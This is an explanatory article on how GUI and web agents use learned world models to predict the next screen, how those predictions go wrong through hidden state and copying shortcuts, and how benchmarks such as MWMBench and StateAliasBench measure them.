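# How web and GUI agents fail when their learned model of an interface is wrong, and how to test for it

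## How agents use a learned model of an interface

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, such as windows, menus, buttons and text fields. A user gives it an instruction, such as to file an expense claim, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls to carry it out. Some agents also use a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the interface will show after a particular click or keystroke. The agent can use these predictions to compare several actions before taking any of them, which is useful because many actions in software cannot be undone. However, if a prediction is wrong, the agent may choose an action to reach a screen that never appears.

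### What the agent receives and what it does

At each step the agent receives an observation of the interface, which may be a screenshot, the page's HTML code, an accessibility tree, or a combination of these. An accessibility tree is the list of elements (buttons, links and fields, with their labels and often their contents) that browsers and operating systems keep for screen readers. None of these observations is complete. A screenshot shows only what is visible in the window. HTML code records the text a field held when the page loaded, but not necessarily what someone has typed since. An accessibility tree depends on labels written by the site's developers, which may be missing or wrong.

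Agents operate an interface with the same actions a person uses. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, runs whole desktop operating systems inside virtual machines. The agent receives screenshots and optionally an accessibility tree, and it responds with mouse movements, clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and window operations (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026).

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the full state of a website, s, from what the agent observes, o = Ω(s), where Ω is whatever turns the state into a screenshot or a listing. An action a moves the site to a new state, T(s, a). The agent has neither s nor T, so it has to predict the result from o and a alone. Facts in s that are missing from o are the software's hidden state.

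### What counts as a world model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey world models that produce text, and they define them by what goes in and what comes out:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is what the agent observes of the state at step t, aₜ is an action it might take, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of what the agent would see next. Under this definition, M can be a network trained for this purpose, an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt, or a program. The same formula fits models that predict images.

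Many agents have no such component. Li and colleagues call these agents, which map each observation straight to an action, reactive. A reactive agent still has expectations of a kind, because its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of text about websites. It would be unlikely to click "Checkout" if its weights didn't connect that button with paying. Gu and colleagues used this knowledge by prompting GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, to describe what a given click would do, and took the answer as the prediction. The same weights can therefore hold built-in expectations and also serve as an explicit world model. The model is explicit because it produces a separate prediction for a stated action, which a tester can save and compare with the real next screen.

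A tester can only infer built-in expectations from what the agent does, because the agent produces no separate prediction to save. A bad click may come from a wrong expectation, a misread button or a misunderstood instruction. Agents that write out their reasoning provide a partial record, because they sometimes mention the result they expect. Published measurements therefore mostly concern explicit world models, and they may not apply to agents that have none. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit world model" differently, for systems from games and robotics research that do have a separate predictor but whose predictions are vectors of numbers that people cannot read.

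### Four forms of prediction

A predicted screen can take four forms, and the choice affects which errors are possible at all.

The most compact form of prediction is a description of what the action changes. In WebDreamer, the system of Gu and colleagues, the model writes only a short text on the action's effects. This is appealing because, as Li and colleagues explain, the code or accessibility tree of a web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while a typical action alters a handful of elements. The drawback is that the agent has to assume whatever the description leaves out. Li and colleagues add that descriptions of change do about as well as full page code when an agent compares actions a short way ahead, but get worse fastest as the agent looks further ahead.

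A description of the whole screen, such as the complete accessibility tree of the next page, takes more computation to produce than a description of the change, but it can be used directly as the input for another prediction. Some systems combine the two. DynaWeb, which is in the survey, predicts the change and applies it to the current tree to get the next one.

Agents that work from screenshots can use a predicted image of the next screen. Guan and colleagues built a model that produces such images for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes what will change, and an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, then redraws the current screenshot to match. They split the work because most of an Office window stays the same after a click. A model that predicts every pixel at once uses much of its capacity on the parts that stay the same, while the change that matters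 may be as small as a highlighted cell.

Finally, the model can write code, such as HTML, which a browser then renders as the predicted screen. Li and colleagues also include in this category systems in which a language model writes a program that simulates the software, and that program serves as the world model. Such a program can store what a text field contains and apply the same rule to it every time, even if the rule is wrong.

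### Three uses

In lookahead, the agent uses its model to predict the results of several candidate actions, then executes the one whose predicted result looks best. Most of the following discussion assumes this use of the model.

A world model can also replace the real software during an agent's training. The agent practises on screens the model predicts, which is safer and takes fewer resources than practising on live websites, but if the model regularly makes the same error, the agent may learn to act on it.

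The third use is checking. Before the agent executes an action it has already chosen, the world model predicts the outcome, and a monitor can hold the action back if the prediction shows, say, a deleted folder. The agent can also compare the prediction with the real screen afterwards. A wrong prediction in lookahead leads to a poor choice at one step, while a wrong prediction in checking lets a harmful action through or blocks a harmless one.

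### One step of lookahead

Predicting the result of an action is useful when an agent can't easily undo it. On a test site that researchers can reset, the agent can instead try an action and go back if the result is poor, a method called tree search. This often doesn't work on a real site. Gu and colleagues give the example of Amazon, where an agent can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings, and the back button can't undo any of these. Guan and colleagues make the same point about desktop software, where undo is limited and depends on context.

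Trying actions on the website itself is also slow. Gu and colleagues timed three GPT-4o agents on the shopping tasks of VisualWebArena, a benchmark of copied websites. The reactive agent took about 88 seconds per task, while WebDreamer's lookahead took 179 seconds and tree search took 786.

In one example of this loop, an online shop's search box still contains the word "toaster" from an earlier search when the user asks the agent to bring up the shop's kettles.

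First comes the proposer, the model that suggests actions. Suppose it offers three:

1. Type "kettle" into the search box and press Enter.
2. Clear the search box, type "kettle" and press Enter.
3. Open the "Kitchen" category.

WebDreamer samples several candidates in this way and then has the language model strike out those not worth simulating.

The world model takes the current screen and the first candidate and predicts a results page full of kettles. It predicts the same page for the second candidate and a page of mixed appliances for the third.

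Next, the judge scores each predicted result against the user's request. WebDreamer's judge, also GPT-4o, gives 1.0 if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if the result is wrong. The system averages these grades over several simulated outcomes and several rounds of scoring. In the shop, the first two candidates would get 1.0 and the third 0.5. The agent picks the action a that maximizes score(sim(o, a)), where sim is the world model. The first two candidates tie, so we assume the agent takes the first.

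It types "kettle". The new letters join the old ones, the shop searches for "toasterkettle", and it finds nothing.

An accurate prediction would have shown an empty results page for the first candidate. The judge would have scored it 0, and the agent would have cleared the box. The error was harmful because it changed which action scored highest. If the world model had only gotten one kettle's price wrong, the scores would have been the same and the error would have been harmless.

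After each action the agent receives a new observation and the loop starts again, so it may notice the empty page and clear the box, wasting only one step. The same mistake could be more serious in a shopping basket. If the quantity field already contains a 1 and the agent types a 2 after it, the order will be for 12 kettles instead of 2.

### Where the prediction and the software part

The failed search looks the same whatever caused it, so a tester who watches only the outcome cannot tell what to repair.

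The fault may be in the world model's input. If the observation was the page's HTML and the user typed "toaster" after the page had loaded, the observation may not include that word. The model then receives the same input whether the box is empty or full, although typing has a different result in each case. This is called state aliasing, and a better predictor would not fix it without more information. The action can also be ambiguous. Some agent tools implement "type" by replacing a field's contents and others by sending keystrokes, so "type kettle" could mean either.

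Alternatively, the word "toaster" was visible in the search box and the model still predicted results for kettles. Its training data may explain why. Gu and colleagues trained their own small world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million interactions collected by a program that clicked and typed on web pages more or less at random. Another model, Qwen2-VL-72B, was given the screenshots from before and after each action and wrote the description that Dreamer-7B was trained to predict. If nearly all the search boxes in such a collection start out empty, "results for whatever the agent typed" is nearly always the right prediction, and training does little to teach the model what happens when a box already contains text. The model also learns any mistakes in those descriptions.

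Errors can build up in a rollout of more than one step, because each predicted screen becomes the input for the next prediction. From the imagined page of kettles, the model might predict a click on the cheapest one, then its product page, then the basket. Each prediction could be reasonable given the one before, even though the action the agent is about to take leads to none of them. Gu and colleagues chose a one-step lookahead because it was the most effective and efficient setting they tried.

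The judge may misgrade even an accurate prediction. For example, the world model may predict a search for "toasterkettle" with no results, but the judge may still grade it as on track because the agent used the search box and typed the right word. The judge also can't catch the error if the prediction is a one-line description of the change that mentions only a new results page, because that leaves out the text in the search box.

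A correct world model can also become wrong when the software changes. Suppose the shop's search box used to empty whenever someone clicked on it, and the world model learned this. If the shop's developers then remove the feature, the model will still predict that a click empties the box. Benchmarks tend to hide this failure because their builders freeze the software so that every agent faces the same test.

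### How well computer-use agents perform now

The most visible measure of these agents is how often they complete whole tasks, and on short tasks that rate is high. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The tasks in OSWorld-Verified take a person about two minutes.

The main benchmark for longer tasks is OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a reimbursement claim using receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email arrives halfway through. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the best agent at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

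In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the company's new model. The benchmark checks each task at about 27 points on average, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes two ways of scoring these checks. The strict (or binary) score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies. The 72.6% is a partial score, so it is comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not with the strict score of 20.6% from three months earlier.

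Even then, the scores are only roughly comparable. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, from a version of the benchmark dated August. According to Steel.dev, a website that collects published scores, this version changed both tasks and grading. Scores also depend on how the agent issues its commands. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% when it could send actions in batches and 49.3% when it could not, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page (the company helped to build the benchmark). Comparing scores within OpenAI's own table is safer, and the progress there is more modest. On the same subset, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

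Later scores are higher, and the lists that carry them do not agree.

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Full benchmark, at release | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Full benchmark | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Offline subset, August version | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version; Anthropic modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |
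| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Full benchmark, maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Full benchmark, maximum effort | Snorkel AI |

As of early December 2026, the highest strict score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5. The leaderboard also lists a score 13 points lower for the same model at the same effort setting, without explanation. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the entries may average several runs or leave some tasks out. Steel.dev gives 32.0% as the best strict score it has tracked, although its own table lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The best agents now probably finish between a third and a half of these long tasks without a mistake, and get well over half of the checkpoints right in most of the rest.

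On Agents' Last Exam, another test of multistep professional work, newer models have improved more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores again include partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

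None of these scores measures prediction separately, though the failure analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* comes closer. The agents of June 2026 handled single clicks and commands well, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. They did worst on tasks that depended on hidden state. The agents seem to have had trouble keeping an accurate picture of the software, but these results concern the expectations built into general-purpose models, and the benchmark does not test an explicit world model.

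It is unclear whether the leading agents use such a model. OpenAI mentions no separate model that predicts screens when it describes computer use in the GPT-6 Astra announcement, and it attributes GPT-6 Astra as a whole to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI may still have used a learned simulator somewhere in training, and the announcement does not cover other developers. Microsoft researchers published the Office model described above as a research system and tested it with other companies' models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the agents. WebDreamer's main results likewise use GPT-4o. These agents are much weaker than those at the top of the table, so the experiments do not show whether a stronger agent would gain as much from a world model or be misled by one as easily.

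## Testing a single prediction of the next screen

The simplest test of a world model uses one recorded step: a screen, the action someone performed on it, and the screen that followed. A tester gives the model the first screen and the action, then compares the predicted next screen with the real one. How closely they match is the prediction's fidelity. The test is quick and can't damage anything, because the application doesn't have to run. But the result is easy to misread, because a prediction can match the real screen almost everywhere and still be wrong in the one place that matters to the agent.

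### Where the test cases come from

Researchers often take test cases from recordings that others made to train agents. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces gWorld, a model that predicts the next phone screen as web code, and MWMBench, a benchmark for such models. The researchers cut recordings of Android phone use into single transitions, so a recording of T screens gives T − 1 test cases. MWMBench contains 500 transitions from each of four public datasets, 686 from the apps in AndroidWorld (a benchmark of live phone tasks) and 495 from popular Korean apps.

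The choice of test cases affects the score. The agent that recorded the AndroidWorld cases had repeated many of its steps, so Koh and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which cut 1,094 transitions to 686. Otherwise a few common steps, such as opening an app, would have counted many times. The data for Guan and colleagues' Office model excludes every transition in which the screen stayed the same, so the 339 test cases can't show whether the model invents a change after a click that does nothing.

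The test takes less work to run as multiple choice. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four language models a web page, an action and two possible next pages, the real one and a similar page from the same recording. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the real page 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Those models are two years old, but the format is still useful for models that produce no separate prediction.

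### What each score measures

Some scores compare the two images directly. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, and MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixels. A higher score means the images match more closely. Other scores use a vision network to turn each image into a vector, then measure how closely the vectors align. All of these scores measure overall resemblance. Since most of the screen usually stays the same, a model can score well without predicting the action's effect correctly.

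Other scores concern the elements on the screen. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use one called element alignment. A vision-language model, which we call the grader to distinguish it from the judge inside an agent, checks whether the buttons and fields of the real next screen appear in the right places in the prediction. The grader accepts a grey box in place of a photograph. A second score, layout integrity, penalises overlapping or misaligned parts. Both scores catch a missing button, but they can miss a checkbox that is in the right place but wrongly ticked.

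The next group of scores checks whether the action's effect appears. For instruction accuracy, the main score in MWMBench, the grader receives the current screen, the action and the predicted screen, and answers pass or fail. Xu and colleagues use a similar score on a ten-point scale, called action adherence. The grader doesn't receive the real next screen in either case, so these scores measure whether a prediction is plausible. Suppose a tap on "Checkout" leads to a login page because the user's session has expired. A predicted payment page could still pass. (StateAliasBench is a benchmark for cases where the visible screen does not determine the result.)

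Action identifiability measures whether a grader can name the type of action that leads from the current screen to the predicted one. If it can't, the prediction probably doesn't show a clear effect. But the grader only names a type, such as "click", so a prediction that shows the result of clicking the wrong button also counts as correct.

When a model predicts the next screen as code, another check is whether a browser can render it. Xu and colleagues found that their HTML predictions averaged about 5,400 tokens, compared with about 120 for a description of the change. Long pages sometimes hit the output limit and get cut off, which leaves the agent with no predicted screen. Rendering alone is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. In MWMBench, 98% of the pages written by the 109-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4 could be rendered, but only 50% of its predictions passed on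 instruction accuracy.

### A wrong prediction with a high score

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter panel in which tapping "Most popular" or "Closest" leads to nearly the same screen, with only the selected option differing. Suppose "Most popular" is selected, the user wants a restaurant nearby, and the agent is considering tapping "Closest". On the real next screen, "Closest" is selected instead of "Most popular".

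Model A returns the current screen unchanged. Model B moves the mark correctly but draws the whole screen slightly too dark.

The screen has 1080 × 2400 pixels, or about 2.6 million, and each option's mark fits in a square of 60 × 60 pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. We assume the worst case for A, in which every pixel in both squares is off by 1. That makes 7,200 wrong pixels, or one in 360, so A's mean squared error is 1/360 and its PSNR is about 25.6 decibels. If B is off by 0.1 at every pixel, its mean squared error is 0.01 and its PSNR is 20 decibels.

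A therefore scores higher on image similarity, although its prediction could lead the agent to reject the right action. The predicted screen shows "Most popular" still selected, so the judge would reasonably infer that the tap does nothing. With B's darker screen, the judge would choose correctly.

Element alignment might not separate the two either, because both show every option in the right place. Action adherence should, since the grader is instructed to score a click with no visible effect below 3 out of 10. Identifiability should also expose A's mistake, because there is no difference for the grader to explain. But if a third model moved the mark to "Top rated", identifiability would not detect the mistake. The safest check here is to ask directly which option is selected, since that is the decisive element.

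### Copying the current screen

Much like model A, some image models largely reproduce the current screen when they should predict what the action changes. Yu and colleagues call this the identity shortcut.

On MWMBench, Emu3.5, an image-generating model with 34 billion parameters, scores slightly higher than the smaller gWorld model on average image similarity (70.5% versus 70.3%) but far lower on instruction accuracy (25.8% versus 74.9%).

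To find out why, Koh and colleagues compared two similarities for each transition:

1. the current screen with the real next screen
2. the predicted screen with the real next screen

If a model copies its input, the two numbers are equal. For Emu3.5 they were nearly equal throughout. Their correlation was 0.92 for Emu3.5, 0.74 for Qwen-Image-Edit, another image model, and about 0.4 for gWorld. The stronger evidence of copying is that Emu3.5's predictions were hardly ever closer to the real next screen than the current screen was. A high correlation alone would be weak evidence, because small changes are easier for any model to predict. Any tester can compare predictions with the current screen in this way, and a similarity score means little without that check. The comparisons in the Office study, for instance, don't include an unchanged copy of the current screenshot, so it is hard to tell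 how good the model's score of 14.9 decibels is.

According to Koh and colleagues, models copy the current screen because many actions change very little, so a copy is often nearly right. Yu and colleagues find that copying becomes more common as the real change gets larger, both in a model that draws screenshots and in one that writes HTML. They suggest that when much of the next screen is new, the model can infer little about it from the current screen, so it copies the current screen instead.

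Both explanations may be right, but the second finding depends partly on how a shortcut is defined. Yu and colleagues shrink the screens to 64 × 64 grey pixels and count a prediction as a shortcut if it stays close to the current screen and the real change is substantially larger. A transition with a small real change can therefore almost never count as one. The method would miss model A in the filter panel, where the real change is less than 0.3% of the screen.

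### Other kinds of error

An average score doesn't show what went wrong. In 2024, Chae and colleagues sorted by hand 50 wrong predictions made by their world model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to describe in text what each action changes, using about 14,000 transitions from WebArena, a benchmark of copied websites.

The largest group, 42%, contained things that should not exist. In one case the model predicted that a page would list several products, including a BMW hoodie, but none of them were there. In another 26%, the model was wrong about how a control works. In an example similar to the kettle search described earlier, the agent typed "restaurants near CMU Posner Hall" into a map's search box without deleting the old text, and the model still predicted the desired results.

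A further 24% were correct but too generic to help a judge choose between two buttons. One described a "comprehensive layout" with "various order-related functionalities". The remaining 8% were other errors, such as describing a page several steps ahead.

These percentages are rough because they come from 50 cases. The true share behind the 42% could plausibly be between about 28% and 56%. The sample also contained only wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

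More recent evaluations measure errors that a text model cannot make. The most basic is code that doesn't render. In MWMBench, 40.1% of predictions from Qwen3-VL 8B, a general-purpose model without special training, failed to render, as did 29.5% from its 235-billion-parameter version. Image models often draw unreadable text. Xu and colleagues also found that their code model simplifies pages and moves buttons and links toward the horizontal centre, so a page can look reasonable while its buttons are in the wrong places. These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be combined to update the 2024 breakdown.

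### How well current models score

gWorld comes in two sizes, both of which Koh and colleagues made by training Qwen3-VL models on about 260,000 transitions. Averaged over the six parts of MWMBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 74.9% on instruction accuracy and the 32-billion-parameter version 79.6%. The same models scored 29.2% and 52.5% before this training. Part of the smaller model's gain is simply that its code now renders, since the failure rate fell from 40.1% to 1.4%. The best other model in the comparison, GLM-4.6V with 106 billion parameters, scored 67.4%, but the comparison covers only models with public weights.

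The scores depend on the grader. Koh and colleagues averaged results from three graders, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On one of the six parts, Android in the Wild, the larger gWorld beats GLM-4.6V by 19.5 points when Gemini grades and by 13.2 when GPT-5 Mini does, but loses by 0.4 when Claude does. Gemini 3 Flash also produced gWorld's training data, so it may favour predictions that resemble its own output. The overall result doesn't depend on the choice of grader, because gWorld leads on the other five parts with all three.

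Even a perfect model might score below 100%. In a separate check on 100 samples, Gemini 3 Flash turned the real next screens into code, and stronger graders scored the results. Gemini 3 Pro passed all of them, while Claude 4.5 Opus passed 86.7%. The conversion to code may have lost some detail, or the grader may have been wrong. A tester can estimate the highest achievable score by giving the grader real next screens before using it on predictions.

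Guan and colleagues report one-step scores for CUWM, their model of desktop Office software. Its images score 14.9 decibels, compared with 11.1 for an untrained image editor given only the screenshot and the action. A score for readable and correct text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.31 to 0.72. The grader's score for CUWM's text descriptions, measured against descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from the real screens, rises from 0.60 to 0.69.

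They also tested whether an agent would choose the same next action from the predicted description as from the real screen. With descriptions from CUWM's final version, GPT-4.1-mini chose the same action 56% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 47% of the time. The last round of training barely changed the grader's score, from 0.683 to 0.688, but raised Gemini's agreement by 3.6 points, which suggests that the two scores measure different things. The low agreement may be partly because the description leaves out most of the screen. Agreement also doesn't show that an action is right, since the agent can make the same mistake from both.

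MobileWorldBench tests text predictions of the next screen on phones. The grader rates each description from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, so the maximum is 15. Xu and colleagues report 12.5 for their own 8-billion-parameter model when it describes only the change, ahead of Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 12.1 and GPT-5.2 at 10.5. When the models describe the whole screen, theirs and GPT-5.2 both score about 8.1. Koh and colleagues point out that the benchmark is easier than real use because it converts each action into words, whereas a model that receives only the coordinates of a tap has to work out what is under them.

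### Was the most faithful format the most useful?

Xu and colleagues compared the four formats by training models to predict the next screen as a description of the change, a description of the whole screen, code or an image. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro prepared the training data by rewriting recorded next screens as descriptions and HTML. The text and code models started from small Qwen3 language models. The image model was a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps, so the comparison is between kinds of model as well as formats.

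Code was the more faithful of the two visual formats. It averaged 85.4 out of 100 across six scores, while the diffusion model averaged 62.6. The gap was widest on layout integrity, where code scored 81.4 and the diffusion model scored 34.1. Code and text can't be ranked this way because the text models were evaluated on a different test with a different scale.

The researchers then measured how much the predictions helped agents, first on recorded screens. The agent proposed three actions, and the researchers checked whether its final choice matched the recording. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 70.4% of steps without predictions, 74.7% with code, 72.2% with whole-screen descriptions and 69.5% with descriptions of the change. For Qwen3-VL-8B, code and both kinds of text added at most about one point, and diffusion images lowered its score by 4.6 points. The most striking result is Gemini 3 Flash's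 rise from 46.4% to 71.6% with code. However, at least one of the three proposals was right on exactly 71.6% of steps, so Gemini would have had to pick a right action every time one was available, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The order changed in live use on AndroidWorld. The table gives the share of tasks completed. It leaves out diffusion images, which took more than 170 times as long as code on the recorded screens.

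| Agent | No world model | Change described | Whole screen described | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

A text format did best for each of the first four agents, which all used a simple framework called M3A. Code produced the most faithful screens, but it was not the most useful format in live tasks, and it needed about four times as many tokens per task as descriptions of the change. The gains from text may not come entirely from the predictions, because only the agents with a world model also had Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. Separating the effect of the predictions from that of the judge requires a measure of decision value, which is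 the improvement beyond what an equally trained judge achieves without predictions.

Xu and colleagues give two explanations for the reversal. The first is that their models had not trained on AndroidWorld, and text held up better on its unfamiliar apps. That may be part of the reason, but gWorld, which also writes code and had not trained on those apps, scores 75.0% and 79.9% on AndroidWorld screens, about the same as its averages. So a code model can evidently handle unfamiliar apps, at least when it predicts one step at a time. (GUI-CC is a benchmark for longer chains of predictions.) The second explanation is that code predictions did worst in tasks that involve typing or editing text, where the rendered page missed small changes and misled the judge about the agent's progress.

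In the last row of the table, every format made the agent, Mobile-Agent-v3.5, worse. This framework adds planning and self-checking, and it often proposed the right action already. One task required several clicks on the same button. The agent proposed them correctly, but the world model predicted that the screen would not change. The judge therefore classified the agent as stuck in a loop and scored the correct click as low as −1.0.

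## Testing for state that the screen does not show

A single-step test makes sense only if the current screen and the action determine the next screen, and sometimes they don't. Suppose an agent on an Android phone moves a file into the Downloads folder, later opens an empty search there and types the file's name. The file appears in the results. In another session, the agent cancels the move, opens the same search and types the same name, and the search returns nothing. The search screen looked the same in both sessions before the agent typed, so a world model that receives only that screen and the typing action can't reliably predict which result will appear.

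In state aliasing, different states look the same to the agent. This happens in the kettle search when the page's HTML leaves out the word already in the box. It also happens when the agent pastes into a blank note, because the text that appears depends on what someone copied earlier, and when it waits ten minutes while a timer runs in the background, because the timer may or may not ring. *StateAct* (2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet total, which looks the same whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. If the agent changes one of the figures above it, the total updates only if the cell contains a formula.

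Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, list what a desktop screenshot can leave out, including the clipboard, unsaved edits, files on disk and programs that have stopped responding. They note that a saved and an unsaved document may differ by a single character in the title bar. The information is then on the screen, but the model may overlook it. A tester should distinguish overlooked information from missing information, because reading the screenshot more carefully could fix only the first problem.

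### Earlier work on hidden state

Researchers studied this problem in robots and learning agents decades ago. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) called it perceptual aliasing and showed how it can ruin learning. In their example, an agent must walk along a row of eight positions to a goal at the end, but the third and sixth positions look the same to it. The agent learns a value for each position, with higher values for positions closer to the goal. Because the third and sixth positions share one value, between their two correct values, the third seems better than the positions just after it. An agent that has moved past the third position therefore learns to step back. This happened even when the agent started with the best possible strategy.

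*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) describes a robot that can only see forward, but whose decision to back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. To solve this, Chrisman added a predictive model, learned from experience, that keeps track of what the robot can't currently see.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the general theory. An agent that uses only its latest observation has to treat all places that look the same in the same way, so it needs some memory of what it has done and seen. It can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and update it after every action and observation. If the agent computes the belief state correctly, its full history adds no information about the current state, so it doesn't need to store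 that history. In one example, a robot starts on one of three squares that look alike, and its moves succeed 90% of the time. After it tries to move east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is on the easternmost square has risen from 33% to 74%.

### The loss that no model can avoid

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), the paper that introduces StateAliasBench, states the condition for GUI world models. A history h is everything the agent has observed and done up to now, and o(h) is the current screen at the end of it. For a given action a, let P_A be the probability distribution over next screens after history h_A, and P_B the distribution after history h_B. The two histories are aliased if

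o(h_A) = o(h_B), but P_A ≠ P_B for at least one action a

A model that receives only the screen and the action has to make the same prediction, q, in both cases. If the histories occur with probabilities π_A and π_B, the lowest average loss it can achieve is

min over q of [π_A · KL(P_A ‖ q) + π_B · KL(P_B ‖ q)] = JS(P_A, P_B) > 0

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. KL(P ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss from predicting q when the true distribution is P. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence weighted by π_A and π_B, measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. The best shared prediction is the weighted average of P_A and P_B.

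In the simplest case, the two histories are equally likely and each leads to one certain result. In the file search, one history always leads to the file and the other always leads to an empty page. If the model gives the file a probability of x, its average loss is

−½ ln x − ½ ln(1 − x)

The average loss is lowest at x = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. In base-2 logarithms that is exactly one bit, the information needed to tell whether the agent completed the move. A more confident model has a higher average loss, about 2.3 at x = 0.99.

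The average loss can be small when one history is rare. If the agent completes the move in 95% of sessions, the unavoidable loss is about 0.29 bits. A model that always predicts the file would then be right 95% of the time, and its average score would not show that it is wrong every time the move has failed.

### How StateAliasBench builds its pairs

StateAliasBench avoids this by testing both histories equally. It contains 800 pairs from real Android apps. Each pair consists of two histories that end on the same screen, followed by the same action with different results. The pairs cover four kinds of hidden state, with 200 pairs for each:

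- whether a file exists in a particular folder
- what text is on the clipboard
- the order of songs in a playlist or queue
- whether a timer is running and how much time is left

The pairs come from 25 templates. Each template specifies how the two histories differ, how they return to the same screen and which action reveals the difference. In one clipboard template, the agent copies some text and then edits the original without copying again, so pasting should produce the old version. In one playlist template, the two histories produce ten-song playlists that differ only in the order of the last two songs, which are off screen.

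The comparison depends on the two inputs being identical. A clock on the screen, for example, could reveal which history came before. The researchers therefore computed a hash of each complete request to the world model, including the prompt, the processed screenshot and the description of the action. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. The hashes matched in all 800 pairs for both models they tested.

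They also had to rule out chance, because an app that behaves randomly could produce different results from the same state. They took one pair from each template and replayed both histories three times, and all 150 runs gave the expected result. For the timers, they advanced a simulated clock instead of waiting.

A program scores each prediction by rendering it and checking whether the visible part shows the right outcome, such as the pasted text or the correct order of songs. This check is stricter than the graders described earlier, which accept any plausible next screen. A pair counts as correct only if both predictions are right. The program also checks some layout details, such as whether a search screen has a keyboard, so not every failure concerns hidden state.

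### Results with the screen, the history and the state

The researchers tested the smaller gWorld and Code2World, a model of the same size that also writes its predictions as HTML. In one condition, they gave each model only the current screen and the action. In the other three, they added the full history, the true hidden state, or a state recovered from the history. For each model, the table gives the share of pairs in which both predictions were correct, with Code2World first and gWorld second.

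| Model receives | Files | Clipboard | Song order | Timers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Screen and full history | 2% / 14% | 51% / 46% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% | 13.3% / 15.4% |
| Screen and recovered state | 80% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 71.5% / 68% | 81% / 86.5% | 79.4% / 80.6% |
| Screen and true state | 85% / 93% | 100% / 98% | 84% / 84.5% | 95% / 100% | 91% / 93.9% |

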